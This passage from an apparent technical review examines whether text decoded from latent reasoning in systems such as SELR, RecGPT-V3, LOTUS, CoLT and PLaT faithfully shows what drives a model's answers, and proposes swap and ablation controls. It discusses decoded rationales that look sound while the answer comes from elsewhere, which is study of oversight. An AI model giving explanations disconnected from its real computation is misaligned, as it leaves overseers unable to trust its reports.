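Zhao and colleagues tested whether the decoded text reflects the model's reasoning by asking GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the text agreed with the model's final answer. In the variant that scored best overall, which favours late steps, agreement averaged 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this gap as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning.

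Correctness alone could produce the same gap. Suppose each question has two wrong options, and the decoded text is a parallel summary that has no influence on the answer. Suppose also that, whether or not the model gets the question right, the text points to the correct option 53% of the time and to each wrong option 23.5% of the time. The table shows how often the text and the answer would agree.

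| Model's answer | When the text agrees | Expected agreement | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | it also points to the correct option | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Wrong | it points to the same wrong option | 0.47 / 2 = 0.235 | 0.24 |

The close match is partly a coincidence, since real questions have varying numbers of options and GPT-4o gives graded scores. But it shows that text with no connection to the answer can produce a gap of this size. Differences in difficulty between questions would widen the gap, because on easy questions both the text and the answer tend to be right.

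A large gap is arguably a bad sign. If the text states what the answer depends on, a wrong answer should usually come with text that leads to it, and agreement should stay high. In SELR, agreement drops by more than half when the model is wrong, which is when an overseer most needs to know what happened. Of the three variants, the one Zhao and colleagues consider the most faithful has the lowest agreement on wrong answers.

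The paper includes one such case. Tom's ship sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the question is how long the return takes. The thoughts decode correctly as 4−1=3, 3×10=30 and 30/6=5, but the model answers 2. Someone who read only the decoded text would conclude that the model had understood the problem.

On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, SELR's agreement score was 0.21 and Heima's was 0.17. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared weights. But SELR also answered more of the questions correctly (65.1% against 59.9%), and correct answers tend to have higher agreement. Both scores are low, so the decoded text often failed to support the answer in both systems.

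Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee full transparency. They add that the usual tests of written reasoning, which edit the text or the prompt, have no direct counterpart for continuous thoughts. However, the experiment in which Ding and colleagues copied values between problems and FLaRe's test with twin questions are both counterparts.

### What shared weights can and cannot do

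A model can plausibly read its own thoughts better than another model can, and the drop in accuracy that Wei and colleagues saw with larger decoders fits this idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls it the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can, with suitable prompting, report on internal computations that outsiders could not reliably infer from its behaviour.

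The evidence is mixed, and none of the following studies concerns continuous thoughts.

- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models trained for the same task, including more capable ones.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help predict that behaviour better than explanations by other models.
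- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. Its experiments trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it only means that a model could describe its own computation, and SELR doesn't train it to do so. The decoding loss compares the decoded text with the reference solution, which GPT-4 wrote for GSM8K-Aug. A model that reached the answer through different steps would get a higher loss for describing those steps than for printing the reference ones. The two runs also have different inputs, so the same weights can use one part of a thought to produce the explanation and another part, or only the question, to produce the answer.

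SELR's decoder reads the same vectors that the model feeds back to itself, which removes one weakness of Heima. This makes a faithful reading possible but does not guarantee one.

### RecGPT-V3's reconstructed rationales

*RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (RecGPT Team, 2026) applies a similar idea on a much larger scale. RecGPT-V3 recommends products on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site with hundreds of millions of daily users. The team built it on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model receives a description of the shopper and a list of recent clicks, and outputs tags such as "cute cartoon car ornament", which another system matches to products.

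A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first writes out its reasoning for each training example, which takes about 2,300 tokens on average. The team cuts this text into segments of up to 20 lines and assigns one latent token to each segment, with at most ten tokens in total. Three alignment tasks then train the model to reconstruct segments that latent tokens have replaced. The report illustrates them with a badminton player whose reasoning has three segments:

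1. The shopper is a serious player who likes full-carbon rackets and premium grips.
2. The recent clicks suggest rackets, strings, grips and court shoes.
3. The output should keep the ten most specific tags.

| Task | Segments still in the prompt | Segments to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Single segment | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Multiple segments | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Full trace | none | 1, 2 and 3 |

In all three tasks the prompt also contains the shopper's data and the final tags:

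reconstruction loss = −log q(hidden segments | shopper's data, remaining segments, latent tokens, final tags)

SELR's decoding loss conditions only on the thoughts and a fixed instruction. RecGPT-V3 conditions on the latent tokens along with other context that reveals a lot about the target text. For example, anyone who knows the badminton player's clicks and the recommended tags could make a good guess at segment 2. The RecGPT Team note that the surrounding context makes the single-segment task straightforward.

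The method works well as a way to save computing time. The team measured the hit rate, or how often the model's top 30 predictions included the category of something the shopper later clicked. It was 0.305 without reasoning, 0.351 with written reasoning and 0.346 with latent tokens. Processing 1,000 requests took 295 seconds with latent tokens and 1,020 with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded tags leading to products with high predicted click rates then raised the hit rate to 0.369.

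The comparison doesn't show that the latent tokens account for the difference in results, because the latent model had also trained on DeepSeek's reasoning and the model without reasoning had not. A fairer baseline would have the same training but generate no latent tokens.

### A rationale written from context

The report says that the latent tokens decode into "a faithful, human-readable rationale". Its evidence is a handful of examples. In one, the prompt describes a shopper who owns a compact luxury car, has bought car stickers and in-car aromatherapy, and prefers cute cartoon-style decorations. The final tags include a cartoon car ornament and a cartoon sunshade. The reconstructed rationale mentions the purchases and the preference, lists clicks on Miffy and Hello Kitty products, and recommends an ornament and a sunshade.

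The rationale is sensible, but a competent language model could write it from the profile, the clicks and the tags alone. Because the decoder sees the final tags, it can fit an explanation to any recommendation. It could cite the shopper's taste for cartoons even if the actual reason was something else, such as a tendency learned in reinforcement learning to choose whatever gets the most clicks.

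The table compares what the decoders in these systems could write without the thoughts.

| System | What the decoder sees besides the thoughts | What it could write from that alone |
|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT | nothing | a typical equation |
| SELR | a fixed instruction | a typical chain of steps |
| Heima | the question | a summary of the question and a guess at the rest |
| RecGPT-V3 | the shopper's data, the final tags and sometimes part of the reasoning | a complete rationale |

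RecGPT-V3's latent tokens also differ from Coconut's thoughts. They are new entries in the model's vocabulary, each with one learned embedding, so the first latent token enters the model as the same vector for every shopper. If the reconstruction prompts work as printed, with only these symbols in place of the reasoning, the tokens themselves can give the decoder little information beyond the number of segments. The hidden states at those positions vary, because the model computes them from the shopper's data, and they may well help it choose tags. But the decoder has to recompute them from the context and does not receive the ones behind the original recommendation.

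### Removing or swapping the latents

A simple control can detect a decoder that writes from context: run it without the latents and see whether its text gets worse. It is best to train a second decoder without them from the start, since a decoder that has always had latents may fail merely because its input looks unfamiliar. The difference between the two measures how much the latents contribute:

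contribution of the latents = loss of the decoder without latents − loss of the decoder with latents

If the contribution is close to zero, the decoded text is not evidence about the latents, even if it closely matches the reference reasoning. The latents may still affect the answer.

In the other version of the control, the decoder receives one shopper's context and another shopper's latents. If the badminton player's latents go into the car owner's prompt, text that still describes cartoon ornaments would show that the decoder is using the context, while text about rackets would show that it is using the latents. For RecGPT-V3, swapping the symbols would change at most how many there are, so the experimenter would have to copy the hidden states at those positions. Unlike a thought swap, this control doesn't change the model's answer and tests only where the explanation comes from.

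Li and colleagues ran the closest published equivalent, but on ordinary activations that no decoding loss had shaped. A decoder answered factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from the activations of a model that had read the country's name. The baseline was the same model given the text instead of the activations. Averaged over six kinds of facts, the better of their two decoding methods scored 0.64 on Llama, the same as the baseline. On Ministral, it scored 0.61 and the baseline scored 0.68. The decoder started from the same model as the one it was reading, but this gave it no advantage over the baseline.

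Their next experiment separated facts the decoder had learned from facts the model had learned. They trained a model on facts about invented people with invented attributes, and decoders that had not learned these facts recovered none of them. When they instead trained only the decoder on the facts, it produced them while reading a model that had never learned them, with accuracies between 12% and 50% depending on the attribute and method. Lucky guesses may account for part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a faithful decoder should not have attributed these facts to the model.

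The RecGPT Team reported neither version of the control. They evaluated latent reasoning for recommendation quality and speed, and their appendix on reconstruction contains prompts and examples, all with the latent tokens in place. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the rationales depend on the latent tokens at all.

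## LOTUS and CoLT: other ways to tie thoughts to written steps

SIM-CoT, SELR and RecGPT-V3 translate thoughts with a language model, which can add text that the thoughts do not contain. LOTUS instead reads each thought through the model's own output layer, which only scores words. CoLT keeps a separate decoder but adds a second loss that compares the thoughts with vectors computed from the written steps.

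### Filling blocks of thoughts in parallel

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, and each run starts from the output of the previous one. Running 12 layers six times gives the depth of 72 layers with the weights of 12. The loops have to run one after another, so each one adds to the waiting time, as *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025) points out. But a single loop can update many positions at once. Ying Fan, Anej Svete and Kangwook Lee take advantage of this in LOTUS, the main method of *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. Coconut needs six runs to produce six thoughts, while LOTUS refines 150 thoughts together in six loops:

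1. The model reads the question once and stores the result.
2. Six blocks of 25 placeholder positions follow the question, one block for each written step. Six blocks are enough for 99% of the problems.
3. The model processes all 150 positions together, adds its output to the placeholders' starting vectors and processes them again, for six loops.
4. The finished thoughts go back in as inputs, and the model writes the answer from them and the question.

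In training, every token of a written step has its own thought:

step loss = −average of log p(token j of step i | thought j of block i, after the last loop)

total loss = answer loss + 0.05 × step loss

The output layer computes p from that one thought. Positions left over at the end of a block have no target. As in Coconut, training starts from written reasoning and replaces the steps in stages.

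One test problem concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The first three blocks read as 3+4=7, 16−7=9 and 9×2=18, each followed by a jumble of repeated numbers and brackets, and the model answers 18. The reference solution has two steps, 16−3−4=9 and 9×2=18, so the model splits the problem differently.

The output layer multiplies one vector by a matrix and has no access to neighbouring positions, so it cannot work out the result of an equation from its earlier tokens, as SIM-CoT's decoder can. The thought at the end of 9×2=18 therefore has to yield 18 by itself, which means the model must do the arithmetic before the output layer reads that thought.

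### The same supervision through a separate decoder

LOTUS-aux keeps the blocks and loops but computes the step loss through a separate decoder, which starts as a full-size copy of the model and trains alongside it. After loop 1 the decoder reads block 1 and predicts step 1, after loop 2 it reads block 2 and predicts step 2, and so on. The decoder receives the correct earlier tokens of each step, as in SIM-CoT, and the finished model runs without it.

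The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent. The LOTUS figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations. The other two columns repeat the results that Wei and colleagues published.

| Model | Written reasoning | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS | LOTUS-aux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 ± 0.7 | 35.5 ± 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 ± 0.2 | 55.4 ± 0.2 |
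| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 ± 0.9 | 69.9 ± 0.9 |

At 3 billion parameters, both versions nearly close the nine-point gap between SIM-CoT and written reasoning, and the choice of reader used in training makes no difference. On GPT-2, using the separate decoder lowers the score by almost nine points, and results vary widely from run to run. Fan and colleagues also tried smaller decoders and found them unstable.

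Much of the gain comes from the architecture. With the answer loss alone, the looped 3-billion-parameter model reaches 63.3%, slightly more than SIM-CoT, and the step loss adds about seven points. LOTUS also uses far more thoughts than the earlier methods. It gives GPT-2 a total of 78 thoughts for written solutions that average about 28 tokens. When Fan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with one thought per block, accuracy fell to 49.7%, and with five it was 67.5%. So LOTUS does little to condense the reasoning. It saves time by working on all the steps at once, which takes 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for writing them out. The saving is larger when the steps are full sentences, where LOTUS is about as accurate as written reasoning (68.1% against 68.4%) and takes 141 milliseconds instead of 964.

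### Which loop the loss reads

A step loss can read each block after its own loop or read all the blocks at the end. The better choice depends on the reader, as these results for the 3-billion-parameter model show:

| Reader | Block 1 after loop 1, block 2 after loop 2, and so on | All blocks after the last loop |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer (LOTUS) | 68.2 | 70.0 |
| Separate decoder (LOTUS-aux) | 69.9 | 68.4 |

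Fan and colleagues suggest that reading at the end lets LOTUS keep improving the early blocks. A separate decoder lengthens the training signal's path, and reading earlier may help by shortening it. The differences are under two points, so they matter less for accuracy than for what an overseer can learn from the text.

LOTUS's output layer reads the finished thoughts, which are the same vectors the model uses to write its answer. In the more accurate version of LOTUS-aux, the decoder reads block 1 after the first loop, and the model then revises that block five more times. The decoded text would not reflect those revisions, so it could include a mistake in step 1 that a later loop corrected or miss one that a later loop introduced. Training the decoder on the finished thoughts avoids this problem but lowers accuracy by 1.5 points.

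### What the thoughts contain

On the 1,319 test problems, the output layer ranked the reference token first for 70.9% of LOTUS thoughts and in the top five for 85.8%. LOTUS-aux's decoder got 64.5% of the tokens right when it continued from its own earlier output, and 84.3% when it received the correct earlier tokens. Part of this 20-point gap arises because one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of a step. The rest arises because the decoder gets information from the written solution that it doesn't get from the thoughts. A low decoding loss in training can therefore make thoughts look more informative than they are.

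Fan and colleagues also looked for traces of solutions that the model had not been trained on. In one problem, a bus driver drives 2 hours a day, at 12 kilometres per hour from Monday to Wednesday and at 9 kilometres per hour on Thursday and Friday. The training solution adds up the hours first: 3×2=6, 6×12=72, 2×2=4, 4×9=36 and 72+36=108. Another correct solution calculates the daily distances, 24 and 18 kilometres. Both numbers appear in the thoughts, 24 with a probability of 77% at one position and 18 with a probability of 14% at another.

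Across 341 such problems, 64.0% of the numbers that belong only to the unseen solution were among the top five words at some position. At its best position, a number from the training solution typically had a probability of about 93%, one from the unseen solution about 1.4%, and a random number about 0.03%. All these problems come from the training set, so memorization may account for some of the 93%, but it doesn't explain why the unseen numbers are so much more probable than random ones.

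This is good evidence that the thoughts contain more than a copy of one written solution, but it also makes them harder to interpret. In the bus problem, 24 and 18 appear at positions where the step loss sets no target, because the training solution has only five short steps. Someone who read only the equations at the start of each block would see one solution, while the answer might come from the other.

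### Does the answer use them?

The decoded steps and the answer sometimes disagree. In a problem about Carla's download, where the correct answer is 160 minutes, LOTUS-aux's decoded steps end at 140 and the model answers 120. In another, Melanie sells a third of her vacuum cleaners, then two more, then half of the remainder, and has five left. The correct chain of 5, 10, 12 and 18 appears in LOTUS's last block, but the model answers 30. Fan and colleagues describe the decoded steps as diagnostics and warn that a model can answer correctly without a clean chain in its thoughts.

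Their closest test of reliance was to run a trained model with fewer loops. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.0% with six loops to 55.0% with three and 22.7% with one. A model of the same size that answers immediately gets 38.3%, so cutting the thoughts off after one loop is worse than having none. The answer therefore depends on the thoughts in some way, but cutting loops changes everything in them, including anything that can't be read through the output layer.

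Running the model with fewer thoughts suggests that the decoded text leaves out some of what produces the answer. With six thoughts in total instead of 150, the model still solved 51.4% of the problems, even though the top-ranked words of six thoughts can spell out only about one short equation. Either the thoughts hold useful information that those words do not show, or LOTUS's training made the model better at solving problems directly from the question.

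A content edit would be more informative, and LOTUS is convenient for this because each number has its own position. In Janet's problem, one could replace the first block with the first block from a version where she bakes with five eggs, so that it reads 3+5=8. If the model uses the step, the answer should drop from 18 to 16. The edit would have to come in an early loop, because after the last loop the later blocks already hold 9 and 18, and the model could copy the 18. Fan and colleagues report neither this kind of edit nor a thought swap.

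Reading through the output layer therefore removes the errors that come from a decoder adding its own content. But the model can still fill the blocks with neat equations that the answer does not depend on.

### CoLT's forward and backward losses

Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*, apply a decoding loss to questions about images. The name stands for Chain of Latent Thoughts, and the method is unrelated to the latent tool calls of another *CoLT* (2026). They started from a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and trained it to replace its written reasoning with three thoughts, which it feeds back to itself as Coconut does. For training, they cut each written explanation into three steps. The decoder is a smaller Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, which they use in two directions:

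forward loss = −average of log q(step k+1 | thought k)

backward loss = average of ‖u(decoder's vector for step k−1) − u(thought k)‖²

In the forward direction, the decoder receives a thought and writes the next step. In the backward direction, it reads the text of a step and produces a vector, and the loss measures how far this vector is from a thought. The function u scales each vector to length 1, so the loss compares only where the vectors point. A third loss trains a small network to predict each thought from the one before. All three losses have a weight of 0.2 alongside the answer loss.

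SIM-CoT trains thought 2 to decode into step 2. CoLT's formulas link thought 2 to step 3 in the forward direction and to step 1 in the backward direction. Text decoded from a CoLT thought is thus a prediction of the next written step, and the decoder may do part of the reasoning needed to produce that step. The last thought before the answer has no next step, so the forward loss never covers it.

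The table gives average accuracy over four of the eight tests.

| Losses added to the answer loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6 |
| Forward | 68.0 |
| Backward | 69.3 |
| Next-thought prediction | 65.8 |
| Forward and next-thought prediction | 70.2 |
| Backward and next-thought prediction | 71.3 |
| Forward and backward | 71.9 |
| All three | 74.8 |

Without any of these losses, the thoughts don't improve on the original Qwen model answering immediately, which averages 63.9% on the same four tests. With written reasoning, Qwen averages 72.6%, still below the full CoLT model. Some of CoLT's lead may come from its extra training on worked examples, so the ablation is better evidence for the losses than the comparison with Qwen.

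The result for the backward loss doesn't fit its printed formula. Hu and colleagues describe the loss as anchoring the thoughts to the meaning of the text, but their formula puts a stop-gradient on the thought, which blocks the training signal from reaching it. As printed, the loss would only pull the decoder's vector towards the thought. Used alone, it could not affect the model, yet the table shows a gain of 5.7 points. The code they ran probably differs from the formula and does pull the thoughts towards the text.

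Larger decoders helped slightly, raising the score from 74.8% with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.4% with 8 billion. Wei and colleagues had found the opposite for SIM-CoT, but their larger decoders were bigger than the model itself, and none of CoLT's were.

As evidence that the thoughts are readable, Hu and colleagues show two decoded examples. In one, the text describes a pattern of circles row by row, including the number and position of the green slices in each circle, and gives the reasoning that leads to the missing circle. The decoder doesn't receive the image, so details like these probably come from the thoughts. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the decoded text is right, or any experiment that changes the thoughts while keeping the question fixed. In the closest experiment, they trained a model with three thoughts and ran it with one, which lowered its score on one test from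 77.5% to 72.3%. Answering immediately scores 66.2% on that test, so a single thought preserves more than half of the gain.

### Matching text or matching vectors

A loss that compares vectors, such as CoLT's backward loss, constrains a thought more tightly than a decoder does, because many different vectors can decode into 12×3=36 but only one direction matches a given target exactly. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2 with one thought per step. Staged training alone gave 31.2% on GSM8K. Adding a step decoder raised this to 34.9%, while pulling each thought towards the average embedding of its step's tokens lowered it to 23.2%.

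They blame both the target and the distance measure. An average discards word order, so 12−4 and 4−12 have the same average. But a model given the correct averages reached 41.2%, only about two points below written reasoning, so most of the drop seems to come from trying to match the target. Chen and colleagues note that a small squared distance does not ensure the right direction. CoLT's backward loss compares directions, and its target comes from a language model that has processed the words in order. These two differences may explain why it does better.

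*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matches thoughts to written reasoning more loosely, without a decoder or a division into steps. It adds 24 learned reference vectors, called prototypes, to CODI and measures how strongly each thought and each hidden state of the teacher's written chain resembles each prototype. The loss depends on how well the thoughts, in a weighted mixture, predict the resemblances of the written states, and how well the written states predict those of the thoughts. Early in training, the weights favour pairs at similar points in the two sequences.

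On GPT-2 this gives 44.4%, compared with 42.1% for SIM-CoT in the same tests and 41.7% when the vectors are matched directly without prototypes. The researchers also found that SIM-CoT's last three thoughts are much more alike than its first three. Of the training problems, 99% have fewer than six steps, so the late thoughts have nothing to decode into. Their own method produces no text, so its thoughts have to be read through the output layer. They did this for a few problems and found the intermediate results, but they say that such readings do not causally explain the answer.

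None of these attachment points guarantees that the model will use the thoughts. Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with a step decoder but without the stages, so that all the thoughts were in place from the start. It solved 18.2% of the problems, no better than the 18.7% it solved without thoughts. Most of the signal from the answer loss still went to the first thought. They conclude that the model stored just enough in the later thoughts for the decoder to produce the steps and computed the answer another way, which would make the decoded steps a summary separate from that computation. But their probe recovered little of the written reasoning from these thoughts, so the decoder may not have made them readable in the first place.

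## PLaT and latent tool calls: decoders used while the model answers

PLaT and a method based on latent tool calls keep the decoder running while the model works on a problem. PLaT's decoder writes the final answer, while the decoder in the latent tool call method writes the intermediate steps, and the model reads each one before continuing. SIM-CoT and LOTUS-aux discard their step decoders after training, so their decoded text cannot influence any answer.

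### PLaT's planner and decoder

PLaT is short for Planning with Latent Thoughts. Wang, Peng and Liu (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, split the model into a planner, which produces continuous thoughts, and a decoder, which turns them into text:

1. The planner reads the question and produces a first group of one or two thoughts.
2. It takes the question and all earlier thoughts as input and produces the next group, and so on.
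3. The decoder receives the current group, without the question or any earlier text, and can write the matching step.
4. When the decoder's text for a group starts with an answer marker, the planner stops and the decoder writes the answer.

A single loss covers everything:

loss = −Σₖ log q(text k | group k)

The answer is the last piece of text in this sum. In the problem about John's three books, group 1 should decode into 3×400=1200, group 2 into 1200/20=60, and group 3 into the answer, 60.

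The decoder can produce only the first token for each group, to check for the answer marker, and skip the rest of the intermediate step. On GPT-2 this took 153 milliseconds per problem with one thought per step, compared with 350 for written reasoning and 101 for Coconut.

Wang and colleagues' first version used the same underlying network for both parts and one group per written step. Their revised version gives the decoder its own weights and assigns one thought to every eight tokens of the solution, so a thought may stand for half an equation.

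### What PLaT's answer depends on

Since the decoder can't see the question, the answer has to come from the last group of thoughts. The model therefore can't ignore its thoughts and answer from the question, as a SIM-CoT model could. (The section on DLR and CALR also discusses answer readers that can't see the question.) But the last group decodes into the answer, so an overseer who reads it learns nothing about how the model reached that answer.

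The earlier groups are more informative, but the answer may not depend on them. The planner has access to the question at every step, so it could compute 60 from the question when it produces group 3, and put 1200 in group 1 only because the loss rewards it.

The first version of PLaT gives early thoughts a second route to the answer. The decoder receives a running average instead of the latest group alone. With the averaging weight of 0.5 that worked best for two thoughts per step, its input for the third group is

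½ × group 3 + ¼ × group 2 + ¼ × group 1

The decoder could learn to disregard the older part, however, and the revised version has no averaging.

The written steps cannot affect later thoughts, because the planner receives only vectors. Changing 3×400=1200 to 3×500=1500 in the decoded text would not change group 2 or the answer. The decoder's only signal to the planner is whether to stop.

Wang and colleagues froze the planner and trained only the decoder with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and valid equations. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by about one point. The decoder can learn to print better equations from the same thoughts, so cleaner text after this training is not evidence that the planner reasons better.

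### Accuracy and variety

The table shows GSM8K results for the revised version, in percent. The first number in each cell is the accuracy of a single sampled answer. The second is the share of problems for which at least one of 128 samples was correct.

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 35.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 93.2 | 58.9 / 96.7 |
| CODI | 40.2 / 69.9 | 54.6 / 72.4 | 57.2 / 83.2 |
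| Coconut | 32.9 / 66.2 | 27.5 / 58.1 | 28.4 / 75.9 |
| PLaT | 18.4 / 76.1 | 36.2 / 80.6 | 39.9 / 84.8 |

PLaT is far less accurate than CODI on a single attempt but more often finds the right answer within 128 attempts. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that PLaT learns a broader range of solutions, but I think the evidence is thin. The planner is deterministic, so the samples differ only in what the decoder writes, and varying the intermediate equations cannot vary the answers when no equation is fed back. In one problem, the most likely answer was −10, and a sample from the same thought gave the correct answer, 10. A decoder that is unsure of the answer will also cover more possibilities in 128 attempts. The extra coverage is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer.

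On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, single-sample accuracy was 36.2% when the decoder received only the current thought and 38.5% when it received all the thoughts so far. Surprisingly, adding the question as well lowered accuracy to 31.6%, and it lowered MultiArith accuracy from 93.1% to 60.9%. This is possibly because a decoder that receives the question learns to rely on it, which reduces the pressure on the planner to put the solution into its thoughts.

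Most of the decoded fragments look sensible. For each thought, GPT-2 produced an average of 4.6 distinct fragments across ten samples, and an AI judge accepted 4.3 of them. The judge was lenient, accepting cut-off equations unless they contained a clear error. Wang and colleagues say such checks do not establish causal faithfulness, and they leave interventions on the thoughts to future work.

### Latent tool calls

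*CoLT*, short here for Chain of Latent Tool Calls, is a method by Fangwei Zhu and Zhifang Sui that sends the decoded text back to the model. On John's problem it would work like this:

1. The main model reads the question and outputs a special trigger token in place of the first equation.
2. A small decoder takes the hidden state at that token and writes 3×400=1200.
3. The equation replaces the trigger token in the context, and the hidden state is discarded.
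4. The main model reads the question and the equation, and outputs another trigger token, which decodes into 1200/20=60.
5. With both equations in its context, the main model writes the answer.

The decoder can be a single transformer layer, so it uses far less compute to write each token than the main model would. The main model then reads the whole equation in one run. The context is as long as in ordinary written reasoning, but the method saves compute by running the main model fewer times.

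Training uses the sum of two losses:

call loss = −log p(main model's tokens | question, earlier steps)

decoding loss = −log q(next step | hidden state of the call)

Each call is a separate training example, with the reference text of the earlier steps already in the context. Gradients from later steps therefore cannot reach the hidden state of an earlier call, whereas in Coconut they can. The hidden state is trained mainly to decode into the right equation.

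The results below are for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Length is the average number of times the main model runs, counting one run for each special token and one for reading the decoded equation.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Length | Average accuracy, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 49.4 | 25.6 | 53.6 |
| Latent tool calls, one special token | 45.3 | 7.7 | 49.3 |
| Latent tool calls, two special tokens | 45.5 | 10.8 | 49.6 |
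| One special token, with reinforcement learning | 48.9 | 7.7 | 51.6 |

Latent tool calls cut the length by 70% on GSM8K and lose about four points of accuracy, most of which reinforcement learning recovers. Zhu and Sui also report that the method beats earlier latent methods, but they list CODI at 13.3%, a figure they took from another paper. Other teams found roughly 55% for CODI with a model of this size, which would make latent tool calls about ten points less accurate than CODI.

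The type of decoder matters more than its size. Going from one layer and one special token to six layers and three tokens added at most two points. Replacing the transformer layer with a simple recurrent network gave only 26.1% on GSM8K, and a decoder that produced just the numbers, leaving the main model to write everything else, reached 17.4%.

Solutions in MATH, a set of harder competition questions, don't divide neatly into equations, so Zhu and Sui made every four tokens a separate call. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 6.5% of the questions this way and 8.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 23.5% using written reasoning. They suspect that four neighbouring tokens are often too loosely related for one hidden state to represent.

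### The arrows into and out of the text

A causal graph shows which parts of a system can influence which others. In the table, Q is the question, A the answer, T a thought (or group of thoughts, or the hidden state of a call) and W a written step. An arrow means the system computes the second item from the first.

| Design | Main chain | Other routes | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT | Q → T1 → T2 → A | Q → T2, Q → A, T1 → A | T1 → W1 and T2 → W2, with no arrow out of W |
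| PLaT | Q → T1 → T2 → T3 → A | Q → T2, Q → T3, T1 → T3 | T1 → W1 and T2 → W2, with no arrow out of W except the stop signal |
| Latent tool calls | Q → T1 → W1 → T2 → W2 → A | Q → T2, Q → A, W1 → A | in the main chain |

In SIM-CoT and PLaT, the written steps are decoded from the internal states that lead to the answer, but the answer does not depend on the written steps. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes text decoded from a looped model in the same way. In PLaT, the question does not directly influence the answer, but this does not make the answer depend on the steps an overseer would read.

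With latent tool calls, the arrows from W1 to T2 and from W2 to A let the answer depend on the written steps. There is no arrow from T1 to T2 because the system discards the hidden state of each call, so T1 can affect the rest of the solution only through the words in W1. If T1 also held the finished answer, 60, in a form the decoder didn't write out, that information would be lost. So whenever the answer depends on T1, W1 is a faithful reading of it. W1 still doesn't show how the main model arrived at T1.

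*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) has a model reason while it reads the question. After every few tokens, a small decoder may write an equation, which a second network converts into vectors and adds to the next part of the question. The text influences later computation but is not the only influence, because later positions can also attend to the hidden states of earlier ones. With 1.5 billion parameters, the model solved 42.2% of GSM8K-style problems, compared with 32.7% for Coconut and 60.5% for written reasoning, and ran 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning.

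One of its mistakes shows how decoded text can help locate an error. A building has 15 floors with 8 units each, three quarters of the units are occupied, and the question is how many are empty on each floor. The model writes 15×8=120, ¾×120=90 and 120−90=30, and answers 30, but the correct answer is 2. The decoded steps show that the model counted empty units in the whole building, probably because the words "on each floor" came last. Amos and colleagues found that repeating the final question at the start of the problem raised accuracy to 48.7%.

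*Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare comparison of the same model reasoning with and without text between steps. The GPT-2 model predicts a vector for each next sentence. It can pass that vector straight on, or decode it into a sentence and pass on a vector computed from the sentence. With vectors trained to predict the next step, GSM8K accuracy was 39.0% through text and 37.4% without it. With vectors trained to reproduce a given step, it was 38.9% and 29.6%. Going through text also made the model more robust to added noise, but took more compute. The sentences apparently preserve most of what later steps need, so on this task an overseer could require the model to reason through text without losing accuracy.

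### Why text in the context may go unused

An arrow shows only a possible influence. In latent tool calls, the main model can ignore the equations and work out the next step or the answer from the question, which stays in the context. Written chains of thought have the same weakness, and experiments on them give mixed results.

Some models clearly use the written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), an earlier paper by Zhu, Sui and Peiyi Wang, reports that when researchers changed an intermediate value, models continued with the new value, much as a program would. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Editing the text of a step changed the answer to the predicted one in 88% of cases. Replacing the model's internal representation of the step did so in 78%, compared with at most 12.5% for replacements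 at random positions. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, replacing the representation of the step produced the predicted answer in only 55% of cases.

Other models usually give the same answer without the written reasoning. When *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Yet on a task about anachronisms, where reasoning helped accuracy least, an incorrect chain changed the answer more than half the time in every model. So a model can follow an edited step even when it would have reached the same answer without any steps. Testing whether a model needs the text therefore requires removing it, not just editing it.

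The position of a step may matter too. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) investigates the hypothesis that a model reading a finished chain follows the stated answer more than the intermediate steps. In John's problem, the last decoded equation already ends in 60, which the main model could copy. The first equation would then matter only if the model had used it to produce the second. One could test this by changing 1200 to 1500 after the first call and letting the system continue. If the system uses the step, the next equation should be 1500/20=75 and the answer 75. Zhu and Sui measured accuracy and length, which don't show whether the system uses the step.

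### Reconstructing the question at test time

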